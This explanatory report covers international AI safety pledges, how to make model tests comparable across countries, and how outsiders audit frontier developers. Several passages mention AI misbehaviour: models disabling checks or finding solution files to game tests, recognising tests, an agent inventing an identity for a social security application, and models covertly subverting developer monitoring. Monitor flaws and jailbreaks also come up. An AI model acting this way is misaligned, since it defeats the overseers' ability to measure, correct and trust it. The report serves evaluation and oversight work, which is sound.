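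| Evaluation | Before deployment, and before and during training "as appropriate" | Monitor capabilities and alignment | Build a common framework |
| Outside checks | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator | Support independent evaluators where appropriate |
| Oversight inside the company | Assign people and resources | A checking team and a board committee | Work towards independent oversight |
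| Publication | A safety framework and how the company carries it out, with exceptions | None | Capabilities, limitations, known risks and non-sensitive test findings |
| Incidents | Share information, as a best practice | Controls against unintended hacking | Strengthen warnings between companies and governments |
| Governments' own promises | None in the companies' text | None | Whistleblower channels |
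| Deadline | February 2025 for frameworks | None | None |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

Both later pledges are stronger on outside checks, which were optional in the Seoul commitments. The Accord goes furthest, calling on every signatory to have an auditor or evaluator. Of the three, only the Paris Call contains promises from both companies and governments and specifies which promises apply to each.

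Neither 2026 pledge repeats Seoul's most demanding promise, which was not to develop or deploy a model if the company couldn't bring its risk below the company's threshold. The Seoul commitments still stand, and the Paris signatories named them as part of the groundwork for their own pledge. But leading companies had weakened their individual promises to pause after Seoul, and a new joint pledge was an obvious opportunity to restore them. Perhaps nobody proposed this, or companies would have refused to sign.

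### The arguments over Paris

Sixteen companies had already made international commitments in Seoul before the Paris Call. The French presidency therefore gave the call too much credit when, according to ABC Color, it presented it as the first declaration to gather companies' commitments to a coordinated international response to frontier risks. The call has a better claim to be the first to try to offer something useful to countries without AI developers of their own. Sierra Leone can't test a frontier model itself, but its officials could read the test results in a public repository before allowing the model into a ministry or a hospital.

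Critics' main concern was what would happen after the signing. Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked effective enforcement, and also notes the absence of shared risk limits. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questioned how much the commitments could achieve without the United States and China, where most leading developers are based.

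The missing signatures are a serious weakness in a common testing framework. If Google and Meta use other tests, the framework won't help governments compare their models with OpenAI's. The two companies could still adopt it later without signing, particularly if European regulators or large customers ask for results in that format.

The participants didn't all want the same thing. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Different approaches are compatible with a shared set of tests but harder to reconcile with the common framework for managing risk that the signatories also promised.

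Libnanews also points out that the Élysée's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. The lack of sanctions is easier to defend than the lack of a timetable, because a declaration that isn't legally binding can't create a regulator or a fine, and governments that insisted on either might have ended up with no companies taking part. Governments can still pass laws separately, and regulators can already act on some misleading promises. They could act much more easily against a company that advertised the Accord's independent audits but never hired an auditor than against one that had only promised to recognise the value of something.

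Omitting dates is harder to excuse, because a deadline is useful even without enforcement. Seoul's only deadline carried no penalty either, but it let outsiders count the companies that missed it. Without dates, nobody can yet say that the Paris repository is late or that a White House signatory has taken too long to appoint its auditor.

Britain intends to continue work on international AI standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027, which might eventually produce a timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI could ask their auditors to write up the non-sensitive results in a form other companies could copy without waiting for that timetable, since they have already promised in Washington to undergo outside audits and in Paris to publish standardised findings.

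## How can tests run in different countries give comparable results?

The standard format that the Paris signatories promised for test findings will make two countries' results comparable only if the testers have measured the same thing in much the same way. Two competent institutes can report different scores for the same model, by chance or because they set up their tests differently.

### How much is chance?

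Suppose British and Japanese institutes both test a model's hacking skills. Each draws 100 tasks at random from the same large collection and gives the model one attempt at each. The British institute records 40 successes and the Japanese institute records 52. The two governments have agreed that a model needs extra safeguards if it succeeds at least 50% of the time, so only Japan reports that the model has reached the threshold.

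To see whether chance could explain the gap, the institutes can calculate the standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies from one random set of tasks to another. For a success rate p on n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

- For the British result, √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.
- For the Japanese result, √(0.52 × 0.48 / 100) = 0.050, or 5.0 points.
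- For the difference between them, √(0.049² + 0.050²) = 0.070, or 7.0 points.

By convention, statisticians start to doubt that a gap is due to chance when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone would produce such a gap less than one time in twenty. Here the limit is 1.96 × 7.0 = 13.7 points and the gap is only 12, so chance could explain it. The institutes' combined results are 92 successes in 200 tasks, or 46%, with a margin of about 7 points either way, so the model's true success rate could be on either side of the 50% threshold. A cautious government could require the safeguards whenever the top of that range passes 50%, as it does here.

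If each institute had used 400 tasks and found the same percentages, the limit would fall to 6.9 points, and a 12-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance. If both had used the same 100 tasks, they would also have more reason to look for a cause other than chance, since neither could have drawn an easier set.

### One model, several correct scores

Test results can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets at each task. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so it succeeds at least once in five tries about 67% of the time. For the same model, a tester who allows one attempt at each of 100 such tasks will correctly record about 20 successes, while a tester who allows five attempts and counts any success will correctly record about 67.

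Extra attempts don't always raise a model's score. If the model could always solve 20 of the tasks and never the other 80, both testers would record 20, however many attempts each allowed. Real models seem to be somewhere in between. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government institutes gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 49% of the tasks, and the other did so in 57%.

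Whether testers should look for a single success or measure the average success rate depends on the danger. A single success matters if a criminal can keep trying unnoticed, but the average rate is more informative if the first failure alerts the victim. Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum threshold for cyberattacks that a model would reach by completing a simulated attack even once. Testers would also need to fix the number of attempts, because a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would reach the threshold 18% of the time in ten attempts and 87% of the time in a hundred.

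Testers make many other choices that can change a score.

| What differs | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Prompt | One tester simply asks for an answer, while another tells the model to reason step by step |
| Tools | A model that can run its own code can check its work |
| Language | Safeguards that hold in English may fail in Telugu |
| Grader | A person may reject a dangerous answer that an automated grader accepts |
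| Model version | One tester may have the model without its filters, or a compressed copy that performs worse |

### The International Network

The main group working on these problems is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China isn't a member, so the Network has no direct way to align its methods with those of Chinese testers.

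The Network's members changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new focus on measurement reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. NIST, the US standards agency, described its aims more politically in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), saying it wanted the Network's work to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

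The Network had worked mainly on testing methods from the start, so dropping "safety" from its name changed less than it might seem to. It didn't intend any of its three joint exercises to decide whether a model was safe to release.

### The first exercise, in November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on two well-known tests. One consisted of school maths problems. The other was a reading test with some unanswerable questions, included to see whether the model would invent answers.

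| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, at first | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School maths, after checking the code | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

Singapore and the United States had given the model the same eight worked examples on the maths test, so a gap of more than six points between their scores was surprising. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's answers and to the way each institute's software extracted the final answer. A model that reaches the limit mid-calculation gets no credit, however good its maths is. The institutes found these causes only by sharing their code and reading the model's answers together, and a standard report with one score per country wouldn't have revealed them.

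The difference in reading scores is more troublesome because nobody had made a mistake. The American testers told the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving their instructions, while the testers in Singapore and Britain used basic instructions. Singapore also gave the model four examples, while Britain gave it none. If governments had set a threshold of 80%, only the American institute would have reported that the model crossed it.

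The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages and found it much weaker in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. But the testers had written their worked examples in English, so better examples might have narrowed the gap.

### The second exercise, in February 2025

This exercise focused on language. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and almost all the other members took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Malay. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

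Human graders found 85% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 74% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, but on privacy English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. A government therefore can't estimate a model's result in its own language by subtracting a standard amount from the English result.

The institutes also had a third AI model grade the answers. Its grades differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 8.3% of the French ones. Most often, it accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. For example, one prompt was a question about whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The tested model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automated grader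 accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human grader thought it encouraged the test. If all the disagreements in Japanese were cases where the automated grader accepted an answer that the human grader rejected, a model with 70% of its answers accepted by human graders would score 89% with the automated grader.

People who agree on what a text says can still disagree on whether it is harmful. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadians who graded the Cantonese answers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was no longer an offence there.

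The exercise also had a smaller part on hacking, with 40 tasks for agents and more than 130,000 other prompts. This time the institutes agreed on prompts before starting. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made reviewing the results much quicker than in November.

### The third exercise, in July 2025

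By mid-2025 the institutes had moved on to testing AI agents. Every member except the United States took part, although the testers used the American institute's version of one set of hacking tasks.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email or a bank account. On average, graders passed one model on 46% of the tasks and the other on 23%. These rates reflect more than safety, because a model also failed if it refused a harmless request or, on some tasks, if it couldn't use its tools well enough.

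In Canada's analysis of Farsi, models were less likely than in English to follow a malicious instruction hidden in a harmless task. The Canadian institute concluded that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, not more careful, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they improved. A model's safety score in one country could therefore fall in the next version simply because the developer had improved its ability in the local language.

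Automated graders did worse at grading agents than at grading conversations. The better grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the agent tasks, depending on the language. People also disagreed among themselves, for instance about whether an agent should send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

In the hacking part, British, Australian and EU testers ran two openly available models on two sets of tasks and changed one setting at a time. The choice of tasks affected the results most. One model solved about 68% of the easier set and 10% of the harder one. Changing the wording of the prompt or removing a single tool made little difference overall.

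The testers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. One model's average score on the easier set fell by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while the other's barely changed. Using the same temperature for every model is therefore not necessarily fair. Seah and colleagues suggest trying a few settings on a handful of tasks first and choosing the best one for each model.

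Some attempts failed because of faults in the tests rather than the models' lack of skill. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. The testers found signs of trouble with the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The same model could score noticeably higher at an institute that fixed such faults than at one that didn't.

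At least one lesson was soon out of date. In 2025, doubling the limit on how much text the models could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, hardly helped them. But GPT-5.3-Codex, released less than a year later, was still making progress past 50 million tokens, so an institute that had kept the 2025 limit would have underestimated its abilities.

### British and American tests before release

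In late 2024, the British and American institutes also jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, the British institute found o1 about level overall with OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Claude was far ahead of other models in biological research, but testers found several ways around its safeguards. Both companies submitted their models but objected that the institutes didn't use standardised methods.

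A company that has to prepare for two testing methods can reasonably complain, but different methods can also be useful. If two institutes find the same danger with different tests, the finding is more convincing than if they had run one test twice. If their results disagree, though, they may not be able to tell whether the cause is the model or the method.

In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let both institutes test their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. But in September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was finished. The British institute wrote that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

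In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name them all (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A second country can therefore check an American result only while the company and, apparently, the American government allow it.

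### What the institutes agree on

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, which appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

1. decide what a test is for before running it
2. explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
3. choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is the model's best performance or its everyday performance
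4. check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts
5. describe each test separately
6. make the main findings clear to non-specialists
7. state how uncertain the results are, and design tests to reflect real use
8. consider different languages and cultures.

These are uncontroversial but not trivial. The seventh would have stopped the British and Japanese institutes in the example from reporting 40% and 52% as if the numbers were exact. The first matters because, according to NIST, many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured. Two countries can then get the same number and still learn very little from it.

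The members left five questions open. They didn't settle whether a test should always come with an explanation of how the ability it measures could lead to harm, or what evaluators should do first when short of time and money. They were unsure how much to publish about dangerous abilities, and how to test a whole product, with its tools and filters, instead of the model alone. They also couldn't agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be, which is a practical problem for the Paris signatories' standard format.

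The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed up in July with its first detailed guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance's most useful idea for comparing results across countries is to separate how a model produces its answers from how testers mark them. Testers should always mark answers in the same way. But if they want to know the most a model can do, they may need different prompts for different models, because a prompt that works well for one may work badly for another.

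This freedom creates a risk that a tester who keeps adjusting the prompt until the model does well on particular tasks will end up measuring how well the prompt fits those tasks rather than the model's general ability. The guidance therefore recommends using 70–80% of the tasks to improve the prompts and saving the rest for the final score, though it presents these percentages as a rule of thumb. With 100 tasks, that would leave 20 to 30, and a score near 50% on 25 tasks has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, which is too wide for most thresholds. Institutes that want both careful prompting and precise results will need much larger sets of tasks.

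The guidance covers only automated tests, most of which measure what a model can do. It excludes red-teaming of safeguards, trials of how much a model helps people, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves problems specific to agents to other documents. Yet companies need the evidence these excluded tests provide to decide whether a dangerous model is safe enough to release. The members plan more guidance, particularly on agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

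### Two ways of reporting

Governments already have two formats in which developers report on their risk assessments, and both are broader than a list of test scores.

The first is the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025 to follow up on the G7's code of conduct. Organisations answer a questionnaire in seven parts, about how they:

- identify and evaluate risks
- manage those risks and secure their systems
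- report publicly on their systems
- govern themselves and handle incidents
- mark AI-generated content
- invest in safety research
- use AI for wider benefit.

The OECD publishes the answers. Early participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as several Japanese companies.

The framework makes it easier to find out what a company says about topics such as its use of outside testers. But most answers describe the company's general approach, so a reader can learn that two developers both test their models for hacking skills without learning which model is better at hacking. The framework also relies on self-reporting, so a false answer could stand until someone happened to expose it.

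In May 2026, G7 digital ministers praised a revised version and said many more companies were taking part. They didn't say how many or mention any check on the answers. They also announced talks involving the OECD and members of the Network on making frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to send the AI Office a report on each of these models, normally before release. The report describes the model, explains how the developer identified, tested and reduced the severe risks, and justifies the decision to go ahead. It also includes reports from any outside evaluators.

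The code also requires developers to show that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the hacking example, this would mean that the score reflects the model's skill and not a misnamed file, that it is informative about attacks on real networks, and that another tester could get a similar result.

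A European official can learn much more from a model report than from a Hiroshima questionnaire, but the public usually sees at most a summary of the report. A government outside the EU that wants to compare two models therefore has to rely mainly on the questionnaires.

### What mutual recognition would take

If tests were comparable enough, one country could accept another's results instead of repeating the work, an arrangement known as mutual recognition. Since 1981, OECD countries have had to accept chemical safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its rules on good laboratory practice. National authorities inspect the laboratories, and each government still decides whether to allow the chemical.

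Nothing similar exists for frontier models. Suppose Kenya wanted to rely on a British test of a new American model. The two governments would first have to agree on the tasks, the scoring, the number of attempts and the acceptable margin of error. They would also have to specify the model exactly, since nominally the same model can give noticeably different results on different cloud providers. A British test with the safeguards switched off would show Kenya how dangerous a stolen copy might be, but not what an ordinary customer in Nairobi could do with the model.

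Kenya would also need a reason to trust the testers. The Network's first exercise suggests how an accreditation scheme could check their competence. An organiser could send every laboratory the same open-weight model and the same tasks, much as medical laboratories receive identical samples for quality checks. Singapore's 89.9% would have stood out, and a laboratory with such a result would have to find the fault before anyone relied on its scores. Passing this check would show that a laboratory could run a test properly, but not that it was independent of the developer.

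Results are hardest to compare across countries when they must be kept secret. If the British institute found that the model could help someone make a pathogen, sending Kenya the tasks and the model's answers could spread dangerous knowledge, but sending only the word "exceeded" would give Kenyan officials nothing to check. The UK AI Security Institute summarises a Canadian proposal to be as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods while withholding dangerous material, such as biological datasets and ways around safeguards. Under this approach, Kenya could receive the score, the margin of error and a full description of the method, and a few vetted Kenyan scientists could examine the rest in London.

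Kenya would also need a right to the results. The Bletchley testing statement didn't give that right to countries that use a model. Without it, Kenya might not be told the results when it most needed a warning, for instance if the American government asked Britain to keep quiet about an unreleased model.

Developers would gain from mutual recognition because they could prepare for one set of tests instead of several. Governments with few specialists would gain even more. But if everyone relied on one institute and it missed a danger, every country would miss it. Governments could reduce this risk by having a second institute repeat a sample of the tests with its own methods.

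### Tests that wear out

Governments could take years to negotiate an agreement, and by then its tests may be too easy for the newest models. The institutes that ran the first exercise already suspected that their maths and reading tests were too easy to show differences between the best models, and a test can't show which model is more dangerous if they all score 96%.

Models can also get good scores without having the ability being tested. The Network's guidance warns that they may have seen the questions during training, or may search for the answers online, switch off the checks they are supposed to pass, or find a solution file left in the test environment. A developer that knew the tasks in a test of dangerous abilities and wanted a low score could train its model to refuse or fail those tasks without making the model any less capable of similar attacks.

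Models' growing ability to recognise tests adds to the problem. In the third exercise, a grader saw an agent invent an identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. The agent described the task as an exercise, so the grader couldn't know whether it would have done the same with a real application form. Testers can look for such remarks in transcripts, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

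Testers usually keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly so that models aren't trained on them. This makes comparison harder, since a score of 50% on this year's tasks may not mean the same as 50% on last year's. Testers can link the two sets by running an older model on both. If it solves 300 of 1,000 old tasks but only 200 of 1,000 new ones, the new tasks are harder, and the threshold should probably come down. A mutual recognition agreement could therefore specify how to choose, mark and replace the tasks without listing them.

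## Who could audit a developer from outside, and with what access?

Somebody has to audit a developer to find out whether its claims about its own conduct are true, because even a test the developer has never seen can't show that.

If a developer claims that none of its models has ever tried to switch off the company's monitoring while working for its staff, an evaluator can put a model in a simulated office and see whether it tries. An auditor would also ask who could steal the model and how the company knows its claim is true, since the monitoring may not cover every team and a manager may have dismissed an alarm the week before a release. Most of the answers are in logs, meeting minutes and employees' memories.

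### What each kind of access shows

The table shows how far different kinds of access would help an auditor check that claim.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Question the model as a customer would | Whether the released model misbehaves when provoked |
| Several versions, with safeguards removed | Separate what the model would do from what the filters block | Whether only the filters prevent the behaviour |
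| Internal records | Read logs, test results and release decisions | Whether the company's claim matches its own records |
| Model weights | Study the model's internal calculations or train it further | Whether it may be hiding an ability or recognising tests |
| Staff, systems and training runs | Interview engineers, inspect the monitoring code, follow a model as it develops | Whether the records are complete, and when a problem began |

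Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind OpenAI's Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model that staff already use could also tamper with its successor's training before any outsider has seen it. Apollo, which specialises in models that deceive their developers, sells evaluations and so has an interest in this conclusion. But the Hugging Face attack supports it, since one of the two models involved was unreleased.

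Even with full access to the records, an auditor who reads only a sample can miss rare events. Suppose the company's agents carry out a million tasks a month, and an auditor reads the transcripts of 3,000 of them, drawn at random, without finding an attempt to switch off the monitoring. If a share p of all tasks contained an attempt, the chance of missing every one would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when p is one in a thousand, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the true share is lower, but there could still be hundreds of attempts a month. To show that there were fewer than ten, the auditor would have to read about 300,000 transcripts. The calculation doesn't hold if the company picks the transcripts.

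Auditors therefore need time and help, and the help often comes from AI. Three outside researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents' judgment as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

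### A scale for audits

A company's statement that it has passed an audit is hard to interpret on its own. Brundage and colleagues want to make such statements comparable by grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how confident the auditor can be in the conclusions.

A level 1 audit typically takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditor can use several versions of the model with different settings, and sees limited unpublished information about the system and the decisions behind it. This might be enough to check a claim about a model on sale.

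Level 2 takes months and also covers the company's general practices. The auditor can remove every safeguard and gets partial access to the model's internals (gray-box access). The company hands over samples of its training and testing logs, information on past incidents, and its unredacted safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough. It also provides records of how it allocates its computing power, which could reveal a large training run it hadn't mentioned. The auditor interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. Checking the claim about monitoring would require at least this level of access, because the claim concerns what happened inside the company.

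The scale then rises to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. At the lower levels, the auditor has to assume that most of the documents are truthful.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

The arrangement closest to an audit at this depth began in October 2026, when Anthropic took in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people from METR have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

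Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. METR's staff can see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude from it.

The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, or technical design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the design because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Withholding the design could matter because if a new one let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out, monitors that read the written reasoning would catch less, and the evaluators might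 not know why.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. In return, the six METR staff involved are bound by confidentiality agreements, and even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

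These terms followed difficult negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a person who knew about them.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than it gives METR, which is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

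METR had already published several reviews of Anthropic's reports before its staff began working inside the company. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The reviewers read the unredacted text and judged, among other things, whether Anthropic's public reasons for its redactions were good. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version of the report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each conclusion that rested on unpublished evidence, so readers know where they have to trust METR.

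In a broader exercise in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which they reason before answering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies did not have any information removed that was important to its conclusions. However, the companies decided which of their unpublished facts could appear in the report.

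### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Sam Altman of OpenAI, like Dario Amodei of Anthropic, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | What the public should get |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, with possible redactions |
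| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | Findings, with possible redactions |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Selected findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the terms of its assessment pilot with OpenAI in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read raw chains of thought, many transcripts and some safety case documents. They can request more and will report any requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this arrangement isn't comparable to employee-like access.

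OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It receives the report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about, so the public wouldn't learn from the report if one behaved dangerously. The full findings, including those on internal-only models, go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also take complaints about access.

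Apollo's six staff have longer, four months, to test four claims:

- training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' control
- strong tests don't bring out such behaviour
- models haven't tried it during internal use
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

This follows the design Apollo Research had proposed in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims. A small team is more likely to reach a firm answer on four claims than on whether a company is safe in general. But if the developer also limits the evidence, the team may not reach an answer on any of them.

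Apollo can't freely use what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team turned off a monitor over a weekend to speed up a training run. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or if Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against published rumours, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true account out of the report if no written record confirms it.

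That engineer might not talk to Apollo at all. OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may speak to, and if any other employee approaches Apollo, it has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

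In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, which asks for an outside auditor or evaluator. But Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Outsiders wanted to know this in the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face attack. On this point the OpenAI arrangements fall short of an audit, though they give evaluators good access.

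Apollo soon complained about the scope of its assignment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". That would make it hard for Apollo to say anything about the third claim, which concerns every model in internal use. Apollo could complain because OpenAI had agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses.

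Outside evaluators at OpenAI didn't have that right a few months earlier. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several, and OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators weren't free to disclose any redactions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

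OpenAI's principles for assessors also let it ask them to delay publishing findings so that it has time to fix problems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable if an attacker could use the flaw, and security researchers routinely agree to one. There is less reason to delay a finding that the company skipped a test, because nobody outside can exploit it.

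### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

METR takes no money from Anthropic or any other AI company. It relies on individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot either, although OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and desks.

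Anthropic has arranged for Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture, and acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would lose business if a harsh report discouraged its clients from using the technology.

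Accountants have long had the problem of being paid by the companies they audit. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that were badly misleading. American law now bars auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, and requires the partner in charge to hand over the audit after five years. The audited company still pays, but its independent directors choose the firm.

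An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make them more honest. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, with a public body assigning the auditors. Rechecking an AI audit would be harder than rechecking a pollution reading, because two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive. There are also so few qualified AI auditors that random assignment might make little difference to who audits whom.

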